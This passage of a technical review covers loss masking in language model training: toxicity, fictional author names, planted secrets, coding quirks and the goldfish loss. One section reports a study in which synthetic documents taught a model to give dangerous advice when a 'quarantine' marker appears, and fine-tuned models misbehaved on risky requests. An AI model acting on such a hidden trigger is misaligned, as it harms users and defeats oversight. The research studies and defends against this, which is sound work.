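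The filter in the Reddit experiment used a threshold of 0.0001, which made it far stricter than a word list. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the corpus behind OLMo 1B, treats 0.0004 as a low threshold, meant to catch even slightly toxic sentences. At that threshold, the Dolma team's classifiers removed 29% to 35% of their web text. Scores from different classifiers may not be comparable, but a filter that flags more than half the tokens in a document probably misses few open insults.

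The classifier that labelled the Reddit sentences may well miss abuse that contains no abusive words. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge. If the classifier misses it too, the masked model trained on that kind of abuse as usual. But Perspective would also tend to miss it in the model's completions. Missed spans of this sort would make a model more hateful without raising its score much, so they are a poor explanation for a rise in the score, unless training on veiled abuse also makes open abuse more likely.

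The shorter runs allow a rough check. Suppose the classifier missed one toxic token in sixteen, and nothing else mattered. A masked model given 320 million toxic tokens would then have trained on 20 million of them, and should be about as toxic as an ordinarily trained model given 20 million. With a lower miss rate, it should be less toxic. If it is clearly more toxic than the ordinary model, either the miss rate is higher or there is another cause. The check is rough because the extra Reddit documents also add harmless sentences, which compete with the missed toxic ones.

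An experiment on image generators suggests that missed items need not be the main cause. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models produced unsafe images 13% to 23% of the time after training on a pool from which a classifier had removed everything it judged unsafe. Three other classifiers unanimously flagged only 0.1% of that pool as unsafe, far too few images to account for the output. Further training on a small, safe set of attractive pictures then raised the unsafe rate for every model, perhaps because it made their images more realistic in general. Image generators are only loosely comparable to language models, but the result shows that harmless training data can raise a measured rate of harm.

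The harmless sentences all come from Reddit documents that also contained something toxic enough to fail a filter, so they are likely to include the complaints, quarrels and sarcasm that surround an insult. A model trained on 97 million tokens of them may more often reach a point where an insult is a natural next word, even though the insults themselves were masked.

The model's training corpus already included Reddit text, 80 billion tokens of it according to *Dolma*, or almost 400 times as much as Wang and colleagues added. But the Dolma team had cleaned that text heavily, while the added documents came from a rougher part of Reddit. The team dropped comments with fewer than three votes, posts that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums, and they also applied their toxicity filters.

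The largest of Meta's OPT language models was more toxic than two competitors on this kind of test, and *OPT* (2022) similarly attributes this to unmoderated social media text in the training data. That explanation was a guess, since the competing models differed in many other ways.

Perspective's scores may exaggerate the effect of style. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scores short texts without context and appears to rely on surface features such as dialect markers and words for identity groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A model that has learned to write more coarsely could therefore score higher without being more hostile.

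**Learning from context.** The masked model also learned to predict harmless sentences from the abuse before them. It isn't obvious whether this should make the model more or less toxic. After a masked sentence, the next token that contributes to the loss always belongs to a sentence the classifier rated low-risk. The model is thus trained to follow abuse with something harmless, which ought to make it less toxic when a prompt ends with a complete abusive sentence.

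The test prompts, however, are unfinished. When a prompt stops partway through an insult, the masked loss does not train the model on how to finish it, as with the prefix "You stupid" in the worked example. Models also produce the most toxic text in response to toxic prompts. In the tests that *OPT* reports, all three models became more toxic as the prompts did. Splitting the Reddit results by prompt toxicity would show whether the masked model had learned to move on from abuse only after the abusive sentence was over.

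Reading abuse as context could also make the model more toxic. To predict what follows an insult, the network has to represent what kind of insult it was, and the parameters that do this also help produce its output. The better probe results are consistent with richer representations of toxicity, but they show only that the information is present, not that the model is more likely to write abuse.

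Further results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that toxic comments are at least reasonable context to learn from. They varied how well a replaced word fit the text before and after it. For models that read the word but weren't trained to predict it, a better fit with the preceding text slightly lowered later loss on clean text if the word also suited what followed, but raised it if the word clashed with what followed. Insults in real comments usually fit the text on both sides, but loss on clean text is weak evidence of whether a model becomes more toxic.

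Comparing the masked model with the low-risk model would isolate the effect of context, and comparing the low-risk model with the control would isolate the combined effect of style and missed spans. With only charts and three runs per model, small differences are hard to interpret. Style seems the most likely main cause of the rise, because the harmless sentences supplied far more training signal than any open abuse that a strict filter is likely to have missed. This is an inference from the design, and Wang and colleagues did not test it. One test would be to add the same number of harmless sentences from Reddit documents that had passed the filter.

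### What greedy completions leave out

Greedy decoding shows only the most probable token. Suppose that after some prompt a harmless word has a probability of 40%, and masked training raises an insult from 5% to 25%. The greedy completion still begins with the harmless word, so the measured toxicity doesn't change. In 25 random samples, however, the insult would appear about once before training and about six times after it. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small change. If the insult rises from 39% to 41%, it overtakes the harmless word and the greedy completion now begins with the insult, although the model has hardly changed.

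Sampling is the more common choice for this test. The OPT developers sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study on GPT-2, sampled one continuation per prompt at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Chatbot users usually get sampled text too, so a harmful continuation with a 25% probability matters to them even if it is never the most likely one.

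A more basic gap is that Wang and colleagues did not report the probability of toxic text itself. Running each model over toxic comments and recording the probability it gives every token would show whether masking leaves a harmful continuation as likely as before. This test needs no text generation or toxicity classifier. Running it on the starting checkpoint as well would supply the missing baseline. Using comments from both inside and outside the training data would also help, since a model could become more likely to produce abuse in general without becoming more likely to produce the specific abuse it had read.

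The choice of starting model also limits the conclusions. OLMo 1B had already trained on filtered data, so toxic continuations probably began with fairly low probabilities. The same result would be much less reassuring on a model that already wrote abuse freely, because the mask itself does nothing to lower a high probability. But OLMo's filtering removed only 5.5% to 7.3% of the web data, because the Dolma team chose a permissive threshold of 0.4 to keep enough text. And the model that Li and colleagues trained on C4 alone still scored 31.15, so a model trained on a filtered corpus can still produce toxic text.

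Toxicity in raw completions also does not determine how a model will behave after its developers finish work on it. When Li and colleagues added an instruction to be respectful, the toxicity score of their model trained with 10% 4chan text dropped from 46.08 to 24.84, while the C4 model's score barely changed, from 31.15 to 31.00. The model that had learned more about abuse was easier to steer away from it. A masked model might be just as easy to steer and start out less toxic, but Li and colleagues did not train one.

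The Reddit experiment can be repeated exactly only while Perspective API is running, and the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Scores from different years were already hard to compare. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which rescoring the prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version of Perspective cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Comparisons within the Reddit experiment are less affected, as long as the same version scored all the models. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to check how a replacement classifier differs from Perspective.

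### Later uses of the same idea

No direct replication of the Reddit experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. Other researchers have applied loss masks to related problems. For example, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) applied them to medical text in models trained from scratch.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) applies the mask during fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a finished model using a customer's data. The method scores every token by how much it is likely to weaken the model's safety, then masks the highest-scoring share across the whole data set. An example full of risky tokens can therefore lose most of its training targets while a harmless one keeps them all. The loss is divided by the total number of tokens, including masked ones, so the remaining tokens don't gain weight. The aim also differs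 from that of the Reddit experiment, because the starting model is already safe and the mask is meant to keep it safe during fine-tuning.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses context-only text to make a comparison between two models fair. One model trains on documents with added reflections throughout its training. The other receives the same annotated documents near the end of training, with the loss counted only on the reflections because it has already trained on the documents. Both models therefore train on the same tokens but differ in when they train on the reflections.

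*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds a newly invented marker token to the training text of a 120-billion-parameter model and masks only the predictions of that marker, so the mask covers no harmful text. The paper compares this model with one trained on the same data and settings but without the mask. Both behaved equally well at first. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the masked model was markedly safer when its prompt did not contain the marker. According to the paper, the mechanism "remains poorly understood".

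One possible explanation is that the unmasked model had learned to produce the marker, and with it some of the behaviour that the marker signals. The masked model was unlikely to produce the marker because the token was new, the mask removed it as a target everywhere it occurred, and the loss lowered its probability at every unmasked position. Toxic words on Reddit are a much harder case for masking because OLMo had learned them before the experiment began, and many of them also occur in sentences that no filter would flag.

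## Masked names of fictional authors

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues masked the names of fictional authors. An invented name is easier to mask than a toxic word because the model has not learned it before training begins and a text search finds every occurrence. After training, the model wrote those names far less often than the starting model had. This is the clearest case so far of masked training making a continuation rarer than it was before training.

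Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The names stood in for copyrighted material, which a developer may want a model to know about but not reproduce. They trained only on the answers, masking the names and computing the loss on all the other words, and kept the questions for use as test prompts. Training took three passes through the data, or at most 375 steps of 32 answers each, and was repeated with three random seeds.

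### Names and facts after training

| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |

An answer counted as containing a name if it included the first or last name of any author in TOFU. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the facts were right.

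One question was what an author called Roshni Rahman is best known for. The starting model replied, "She is an Indian actress, model, and producer." The ordinarily trained model began "Roshni Rahman is best known for her work" and gave the correct genre, chick lit. The masked model gave the same genre but began "She is best known for writing books".

The masked model gave about three-quarters as many fully correct answers as the ordinarily trained one, and six times as many as the starting model. Seeing the name as context, without being trained to produce it, was enough for the model to learn to connect facts with it. Part of the gap in accuracy between the masked and ordinarily trained models may come from the test, since a model that avoids names will fail any question that asks for one.

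The count of names is a little rough. Some printed answers break off mid-sentence after fewer than twenty words, so the count misses any name that would have come later. It also includes common first names such as Evelyn, even if they refer to someone else. Neither problem is likely to explain so large a difference as that between 57.5% and 4.1%.

### Where the starting model got the names

The starting model had not seen these authors in training. Wang and colleagues explain that it wrote their names so often because it copied them from the questions. Masked training therefore reduced mostly the repetition of names from the prompt.

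The same mask could give a different result on a test where the prompt describes one of the fictional authors and asks for the name. The starting model would almost never produce the invented name, so masked training could hardly make it less likely and would leave its probability about the same, whereas ordinary training would raise it. This test may be more relevant to a developer worried about copyright, because a user who types a name already has it.

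### Whether removing the incentive is enough

This experiment led Wang and colleagues to their view that removing the incentive to write a token is "sufficient to discourage" a model from writing it. Their comparison model suggests that this is at most part of the explanation. Ordinary training kept the incentive, since names counted fully towards the loss, but the share of answers with a name still fell from 57.5% to 34.3%. That is a drop of 23 percentage points, compared with 53 with the mask. The ordinary runs varied a good deal (the reported spread is 9.2 points either way), but even the top of that range is well below the starting model's share. Something else in the training answers must have discouraged names, and the masked model trained on it too.

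The unmasked alternatives are the obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues print four of the training answers, and only one opens with the author's name. Two open with introductory phrases ("Having been brought up by a counselor and a professor" and "As a writer of the true crime genre"), and the fourth opens with "Some of". None opens with a pronoun, although the second sentence of the answer about Rahman begins with "Her".

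Leaving the questions out of training gives these openings more influence. Every answer then starts from the same context, the beginning of a text, and this context recurs with many different continuations, like the one in the worked example. With the names masked, the loss there is lowest when the model never opens with a name. (This assumes that the training script puts a marker before each answer, because a model makes no prediction for a token with nothing in front of it.)

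Once an answer has named its author, it can refer back to them by name or with a pronoun. If it uses a pronoun 60% of the time, the name 20% and some other wording 20%, masking the names raises the best predicted probability for the pronoun from 60% to 75% and lowers that for the name from 20% to zero. The masked data thus train the model to use a pronoun for anyone the text has already named. At test time, this usually includes the author from the start of the answer, because the question has just named them.

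This is an inference from the mechanism, and Wang and colleagues did not test it, but it fits what they saw. The masked model wrote "he" or "she", or left out the subject. The starting model could already do this, as its answer about Rahman shows, so training only had to change how often the model used each of two ways of answering it already had.

One could check this by rewriting the answers so that they always open with the author's name and never use a pronoun, then masking the names as before. The names should still become rare if removing the incentive is sufficient, but much of the copying should remain if the alternatives are responsible.

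### Words that are never a target

There may be a further reason for the drop. If a developer masks every occurrence of a word, training can push the word down at positions that have nothing to do with the masked ones. Adding the mask to the worked example's gradient on a token's output vector, and summing over positions, gives

∂L/∂w(v) = Σᵢ mᵢ (pᵢ(v) − yᵢ(v)) hᵢ

Each unmasked occurrence of v pulls w(v) towards the hidden vector at its position, and every other unmasked position pushes w(v) away from the hidden vector there. When all occurrences of v are masked, training only pushes w(v) away from the hidden vectors at unmasked positions.

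Each downward push is small if the word is already improbable, so a single unmasked occurrence can undo many of them. At a probability of 0.1%, one occurrence pulls upward with a weight of 0.999, as much as 999 downward pushes from positions with similar hidden vectors. A mask therefore has to cover nearly every occurrence of a word for these pushes to drive its probability down.

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) split the gradient for rare tokens along the same lines and tested the effect of the pushes. They trained a small transformer on WikiText-103, a standard text dataset, and weakened the pushes on rare tokens. The perplexity of those tokens (the exponential of their average loss, so lower is better) fell from 439 to 75, while that of frequent tokens barely changed. The generated text contained 345 different rare tokens instead of 91, compared with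 300 in human text. So in ordinary training, the pushes from other positions do keep words out of a model's output, even words that the model sometimes has to predict.

Some tokens are never targets. Developers often build a model's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a few entries, such as fragments of usernames, hardly occur in training. These "glitch tokens" were found to make models behave strangely. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) show how to find them automatically. Training moves the output vectors of all such tokens in a similar direction, away from the model's average output. Land and Bartolo suggest that this lets a model give "highly negative logits" to tokens that are never the right prediction.

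Their check on a suspected token resembles the copying in the TOFU experiment. They wrote repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to repeat an ordinary token, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all of them. In a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, 191 of 49,575 tokens met this criterion, meaning the model was unlikely to write them even when they were in the prompt.

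*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Many of GPT-2's known glitch tokens never occur in a sample of 9 billion tokens of web text. Long output vectors, many of which belong to rare tokens, also tended to point away from a constant vector that GPT-2 adds just before computing its logits, which would lower those tokens' probability in every context. The link between training and output vectors is regular enough that *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses it to estimate how often each of 256 tokens appeared during a model's training. A developer could similarly compare the output vector of a masked word with those of tokens known to be unused.

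In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) give the closest parallel to the missing names. They trained small transformers from scratch on logic problems whose variables were single tokens, and kept 100 tokens out of the training data. At test time they used these unseen tokens as variables, so the model had to copy them from the question to reason correctly. A standard transformer failed because it had learned not to generate them. It either ignored the unseen variable or replaced it with a familiar one.

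The training also masked the loss on the whole of each question, including the familiar variables. The model still wrote those variables without trouble because they were also targets in the worked reasoning that followed. The tokens it could not produce were those that had never been a target anywhere.

When Lazić and colleagues froze the token vectors at their random starting values, the models could copy unseen tokens. This supports the idea that training on other tokens causes the avoidance. But two facts complicate the evidence. These models used the same vectors for reading and writing, and training had also made the vectors of unseen tokens nearly identical, which makes several unseen variables hard to tell apart.

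None of these studies masked a name, and most of the tokens they examined were absent from both the context and the targets. The marker that opens a text is a closer match, because it appears constantly in the input but is never a target. Land and Bartolo expect a measure based on input vectors to miss such a marker, since appearing in the input is enough to train its input vector. A fully masked name would likewise have a trained input vector and an output vector that training only pushes away. Some models use one vector for both purposes, which mixes the two effects.

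How much starvation contributed to the TOFU result can again only be inferred. The starting model had spent most of its training learning to predict the pieces of these names, and the fine-tuning lasted at most 375 steps. An unusual surname also tends to span several tokens, some of which may occur in other words in the answers and so remain targets. Most of the push would come from places where the model gave a name substantial probability, and in most of those places a pronoun replaced the name. Competition from pronouns and other openings is probably the larger cause. Freezing the output vectors during masked fine-tuning would be a simple way to test this.

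### A marker that the model reads but does not write

The invented marker in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* is closer to a pure case of abstention, because it is a new token and the mask removes it as a target everywhere. The aim is for the model to condition on the marker without learning to produce it.

The 120-billion-parameter model first trained on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. In these, an AI gives dangerous advice or otherwise misbehaves in a special mode denoted by the marker, and behaves well outside it. The researchers generated about 459,000 of these documents, each required to contain the marker at least once, so the version without a mask trained on predicting it hundreds of thousands of times. Both versions then trained on ordinary conversations and finally on risky advice, with the marker in the system prompt (the standing instructions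 at the start of a conversation).

Without the marker in the prompt, the masked model misbehaved on 21% of new requests for advice, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. When the researchers put the marker back in the prompt, the masked model misbehaved about as much as the comparison model, so it had clearly learned what the marker meant even though it was never trained to write it.

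The researchers could not explain why the unmasked version was less safe. One test would be to block the marker during generation. If the two versions are then equally safe, the unmasked model had been writing the marker itself and acting accordingly. If the unmasked version is still less safe, the difference must lie in the model's internal states. The comparison covers only one model size, and the method as a whole worked less reliably at 30 and 550 billion parameters.

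The mask also did not confine the marker's meaning to that one token, so the model could still express the same idea in other words. The marker's name includes the word "quarantine", which the researchers had told the document generator not to use anywhere else. When the prompt said in plain English that the model was in "quarantine mode", misbehaviour rose from 21% to 51% on requests for advice and from 17% to 37% on the broader tests. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own outputs, the models began describing their own state with the word "quarantine".

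### Why common words are different

Starvation is promising for names and slurs because a developer can mask the word nearly everywhere. Harmful instructions and advice seldom contain such a word. For example, the AI in one of the synthetic documents uses only ordinary words when it recommends rest, ice and ibuprofen to a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm. Those symptoms can be signs of a heart attack, so the advice could be fatal.

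Even with that answer masked, all of its words would still be targets elsewhere. "Rest", "ice" and "ibuprofen" also appear in sound advice about sprained ankles, and each occurrence there pulls the word's output vector back up. This follows from the gradient given above, though no experiment seems to have tested it directly. Masking more copies of the harmful answer would not help unless the developer also masked the harmless uses, and then the model would lose the ability to give good advice about ankles.

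The combination of those words after that question can become less likely only if the training data includes an unmasked alternative, such as answers to similar questions that tell the user to call an ambulance. Without such answers, the advice about ankles might even make the harmful answer more likely, because a question about pain after a gym session resembles a question about a sprain.

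## Masked private details and coding habits

A loss mask can easily keep a model from learning an account number or a random password, because the string appears only where someone has written it down and no other text gives any clue to its characters. Dangerous medical advice is harder to keep out because its everyday words also appear in other text.

An account ID of twelve random letters and digits has 36¹² possible values. A model that has learned the format perfectly but has never trained on a particular ID therefore gives it a probability of about one in five quintillion. Training on other customers' IDs can teach the model the format but not the characters in this one, so the masked ID stays at its near-zero starting probability and the mask doesn't need to suppress it.

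### An invented signature in old emails

Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested loss masking on the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using emails from the energy company Enron. They added an invented signature to 100 of the emails, with the name Blizzard T. Husky, a street address, a phone number and an email address. They fine-tuned one model on these emails normally and another with the signature masked, then drew 100 samples from each.

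After three passes through the emails, the ordinary model reproduced the signature word for word every time when the prompt was "Best Regards" and the name, and 47% of the time when the prompt was a single space. After one pass, the figures were already 86% and 15%. The masked model never reproduced the signature with either prompt, after one pass or three.

Kosireddy and Lucas did not test the starting model, but it would almost certainly not have produced a signature they had just made up. Masking left the signature about as unlikely as it was before training, which was enough in this case.

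Zero in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The count also includes only complete, exact copies, so a model that wrote the phone number alone would have passed. Kosireddy and Lucas argue that their findings should extend to larger models because those memorise more. That is a good reason to expect ordinary training to leak the signature at any size, but it doesn't show that a mask would work as well in a model that is better at inferring things from context.

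In a second experiment, they masked the phrase "milk represent particular" in 100 emails that each ended with a notice about a watermark. When prompted with the phrase, the masked model wrote the notice 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the ordinary model. When given a blank prompt, the masked model never wrote the phrase, while the ordinary model wrote it 6% of the time. As with the invented "quarantine" marker, the masked model learned what the phrase meant without learning to write it.

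### Finding secrets by their improbability

Kosireddy and Lucas had inserted the signature themselves, so they knew where it was. A developer with real data has to find the secrets first. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) look for secrets by their unpredictability, which also makes them easy to mask.

Their method runs a public reference model, one that has never seen the private data, over the training text. For each window of four tokens it computes the average surprise:

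L = −¼ Σⱼ log p_ref(tⱼ | earlier tokens)

L is 0.7 if the reference model gives each token in a window a probability of one half, and 6.9 if it gives each a probability of one in a thousand. The method selects every window whose L reaches a chosen threshold. In the tests on private values, it then masked a token only if it had selected all four windows containing that token.

A further step masks every exact repeat of a masked string in the same person's data, because the reference model can copy a password from its first mention in a document and so may predict a second mention easily.

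To test the method, Tyagi and colleagues at OpenAI invented 100 private values and planted each in 100 chats about a code library for reading spreadsheets. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, on these chats and some clean ones. An attacker then received roughly the first three-quarters of a value, without any surrounding code, and sampled 128 continuations from the model. The attack succeeded if any continuation matched the hidden ending with errors of no more than 35% of the ending's length in tokens.

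After ordinary training, the attack recovered 66.3% of the values. With the strongest mask, it recovered 2.3%, none of them exactly. When the same number of tokens was masked at random, the attack still recovered between 66% and 80%, so the benefit came from the choice of tokens.

With a single sample per value, the attack on the ordinary model recovered only 24.7%, so a developer who tested each secret once would have missed most of what the model could reveal.

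Tyagi and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch. Their mask cut extraction from 97% to 2%, while random masking left it above 90%. But every version first trained without a mask on 250 million tokens, 1.7 million of which came from the code containing the private values. The 2% could mean the model learned little about the values in that first stage, or it could mean the model forgot them during the masked stage. Running the extraction attack between the two stages would have shown which.

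Masking also kept much more of the useful data than deletion did. Removing every chat that contained a masked token cut extraction to 2%, but left only 293 of the 11,250 chats. The resulting model solved 28% of the coding tasks within five attempts, compared with 67% for the masked model and 61% for the ordinary one.

Another run tested whether letting the model read the secrets had done any harm. In this run, the model was neither trained to predict the masked tokens nor able to attend to them. The attack recovered four of the 100 values, compared with an average of 2.3 across three runs with the loss mask alone. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that leaving the values readable made them easier to extract.

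### Guessable values and random ones

Of the four types of planted values, usernames such as "afarrell_260" and folder paths ending in a person's name are partly guessable, while account IDs and recovery credentials are random. If leaks under masking came from guessing, the usernames and paths should have leaked most. The table shows the percentage of each type that the attack recovered after fine-tuning.

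| Share of private tokens the mask was set to catch | Usernames | Folder paths | Account IDs | Recovery credentials | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 9.3 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 74.7 | 66.3 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 36.0 | 41.3 | 6.7 | 21.3 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Exactly the labelled values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guessable types of private detail did not leak more. Under the strongest mask, only account IDs leaked, and those are random. In the last row, where the mask covered exactly the labelled values, the same attack recovered nothing, so lucky guesses cannot explain the remaining 9.3%. The more likely cause is private tokens that the surprise threshold missed. The mask covered 98.5% of private tokens after the method copied it to repeats.

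The missing 1.5% could do more damage than its size suggests if it falls on the same few strings each time. Tyagi and colleagues point out that two masks covering the same share of private tokens can carry different risks, because one may leave every copy of some value exposed.

This is a limited test of guessability because the attacker saw only the start of each value and was never told whose it was. Somebody who knew that the path belonged to Arman Farrell could complete "arman_" without learning anything from the model. Usernames leaked little even under ordinary training, perhaps because three-quarters of a short username is very little context for the model.

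### Coding habits

A habit is harder to mask than a password because it has no fixed wording. Tyagi and colleagues invented ten programmers, each with one harmless quirk, such as ending Python statements with semicolons or wrapping expressions in double parentheses. Each programmer contributed 400 working programs. For this test, the method compared each two-token window with its neighbours instead of using a single threshold, since a stray semicolon stands out only against the code around it.

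They then gave the fine-tuned models new tasks, sampled five solutions to each, and checked whether at least one showed the quirk in question. At least one did in 24% of cases after ordinary training, 1.3% with the mask, and 1% when the mask covered exactly the labelled quirks.

None of the prompts identified a programmer, so a model that matched the training data perfectly would show any given quirk in a tenth of its solutions. A set of five solutions would then contain the quirk at least once 41% of the time. The ordinary model's 24% corresponds to about one solution in twenty, and the masked model's 1.3% to about one in 400.

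Unlike a password, a quirk also has unmasked alternatives. All ten programmers worked on tasks from the same pool, so where one typed a semicolon, the other nine had usually just ended the line. With the semicolons masked, those plain line endings are the only targets left, and training on them lowers the semicolon's probability. GPT-OSS-20B probably seldom wrote such semicolons before training. A low starting probability and training on plain line endings both favour a low rate, and the experiment can't separate their effects without a measurement of the starting model.

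Random masking didn't protect the private values at all, but it cut the quirks to 8.5%. The reason isn't obvious, because a random mask removes ordinary and peculiar tokens alike and so leaves each quirk's share of the targets about the same.

A stronger surprise mask reduced the quirks a little further, to 0.8%, but also cut the share of tasks the model solved from 38% to 21%. Quirky code resembles ordinary code much more than a random credential does, so a mask that catches more quirks also removes more of what the model needs to learn. When Tyagi and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 from scratch, masking reduced the quirk rate from 32% to between 4% and 8%, or to 2% when the mask was exact.

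### Unmasked copies

Masking keeps a secret out of the model only if it covers nearly every copy. If the developer misses one span in a context where everything else is masked, that span becomes the model's most likely prediction there, as in the worked example.

Giving the private tokens less weight instead of none has a similar drawback. In a single run, Tyagi and colleagues multiplied the gradient from those tokens by 0.25. The attack still recovered 32% of the values, about half as many as after ordinary training. Each value appeared 100 times in the data, so the model could learn many of them even with a quarter of the usual gradient.

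The danger of an unmasked copy depends on what comes before it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' queries and added 64 invented customers, each with a random four-digit code. Only the answer, which always contained the code, counted towards the loss. The query contained the code in some runs and "[redacted]" in others. After training, they hid the code from the query and ranked the true code among all 10,000 possibilities by the probability the model gave it.

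The typical code ranked first after 16 appearances when the training queries left it out. When the queries included it, the typical code still ranked below about 4,300th after 64 appearances, close to the 5,000th place expected by chance. The model trained on those queries had learned to copy the code from the query, and it repeated a different code every time the query contained one.

This suggests that when masking misses a copy of a private detail, the mistake is much less harmful if the same detail appears earlier in the document, even if that earlier mention is masked. The model can predict the missed copy by looking back, so training on it does little to make the model memorize the detail. Without an earlier mention, the model has to predict the detail from the customer's name or whatever else precedes it, which teaches the model to recall it. The experiment used complete and consistent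 pairs of queries and answers, so the effect may be weaker in messier documents.

There doesn't seem to be a safe number of missed copies, because learning to recall some secrets apparently makes a model quicker to learn others. In the same banking task, codes that appeared four times typically ranked around 970th when every other code also appeared four times, but first when some of the others appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues found similar interactions in other models.

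Timing also matters, and its effect depends on the learning rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, the typical code ranked around 780th after eight appearances in the first fifth of training, and first after eight in the last fifth. With a learning rate that shrank during training, it ranked about 23rd after early copies and about 4,000th after late ones. A leak test on a handful of planted secrets is therefore weak evidence about a real secret with a different number of copies at different points in the run.

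### Near-duplicates

Copies that differ slightly are harder to catch than exact ones, and research on a related method, the goldfish loss, shows the problems this can cause. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to stop models from reciting long passages, such as chapters of a novel. It masks a fixed fraction of all tokens, for example one in four, whether or not they are sensitive, so that a model reciting the passage has to guess at each gap.

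The model can guess most of the masked tokens correctly and still fail to recite the passage. If it gives each trained token a probability of 0.999 and each masked one 0.95, it reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time with no mask, but only 1% of the time with every third token masked. Each masked token is still very likely on its own, so this approach suits long passages better than short secrets.

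Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. With ordinary training, the model memorised 84 of the articles word for word. With the goldfish loss, which masks some tokens so that the model isn't trained to predict them, it memorised none. They also trained a smaller model with one token in four masked. Even after 50 passes over the texts, its output first departed from the original at a masked token in 81% of cases.

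This works only if every copy of a passage has the same tokens masked. If a quarter of the tokens in each copy are masked at random, four copies are enough for the model to be trained to predict 99.6% of the tokens at least once. Random masking did so little for private values with 100 copies each for the same reason. Hans and colleagues therefore choose whether to mask each token using a hash, a number computed only from the few tokens before it, so that identical passages are masked in the same places.

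The hash changes if any of those preceding tokens changes. Hans and colleagues warned that near-duplicates might leak for this reason, and *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, found the weakness in practice. Its hash covered the preceding 50 tokens, so an extra line break or a different split of a word into tokens was enough to change it. One such difference can change which of the next 50 tokens are masked, and the model then trains on words in one copy that it skipped in another.

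The goldfish loss works well against exact copying. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested it on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using passages from old books and masking only 2% of the tokens. After 128 exposures, the normally trained 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most passages with an overlap score above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect copy. With the goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4.

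Surprise masking has a similar problem, because it copies a mask only to exact repeats. If a phone number appears as "906.555.1234" in one email and "(906) 555-1234" in another, the second is masked only if it is surprising enough on its own. Converting phone numbers to a standard format before searching for repeats would catch this case, but not a number written out in words.

Masking a secret also doesn't hide that the model trained on the document. Hans and colleagues tried to tell training articles from unseen ones by how well the model predicted them. Their better test still identified over 60% of the training articles while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. This is unsurprising, since most of each article was still a training target. Being able to detect this matters if a person's presence in a data set is itself private.

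### Text that gives the secret away

Many private details follow a pattern. If a company's email addresses all have the form "first name, dot, last name", a model that knows the pattern can work out an employee's address even if the developer has masked every copy of it. Part of a masked card number may also appear elsewhere, as in "the card ending in 1234", and the model trains on those four digits unless the classifier flags that sentence too. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still learn masked information through context or repetition.

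A model can assign substantial probability to details like these before training starts. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to classify synthetic financial documents. Personal details appeared in the documents but not in the answers. Given the 50 tokens before each detail, the model completed 10.0% of the details correctly before fine-tuning and 11.3% after. The details occasionally included common made-up ones such as "John Doe", which any language model might guess.

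Szep and colleagues do not state whether the documents counted towards the loss, so the rise from 10.0% to 11.3% is not evidence about masking. The starting figure is still useful, because it shows that a mask that worked perfectly and changed nothing else would leave a tenth of these details extractable. Someone who tested the model only after training could easily mistake them for leaks.

The same model behaved differently on German hospital letters, where the task was to write the follow-up plan. It correctly completed 775 postcodes before fine-tuning and 30 afterwards. Szep and colleagues had replaced personal details in the training answers with placeholders, and the fine-tuned model wrote placeholders about two and a half times as often as the starting model. They think this partly explains why it revealed less. Unlike a loss mask alone, the placeholders gave the model something to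 write in place of a personal detail.

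## Masked medical text in models trained from scratch

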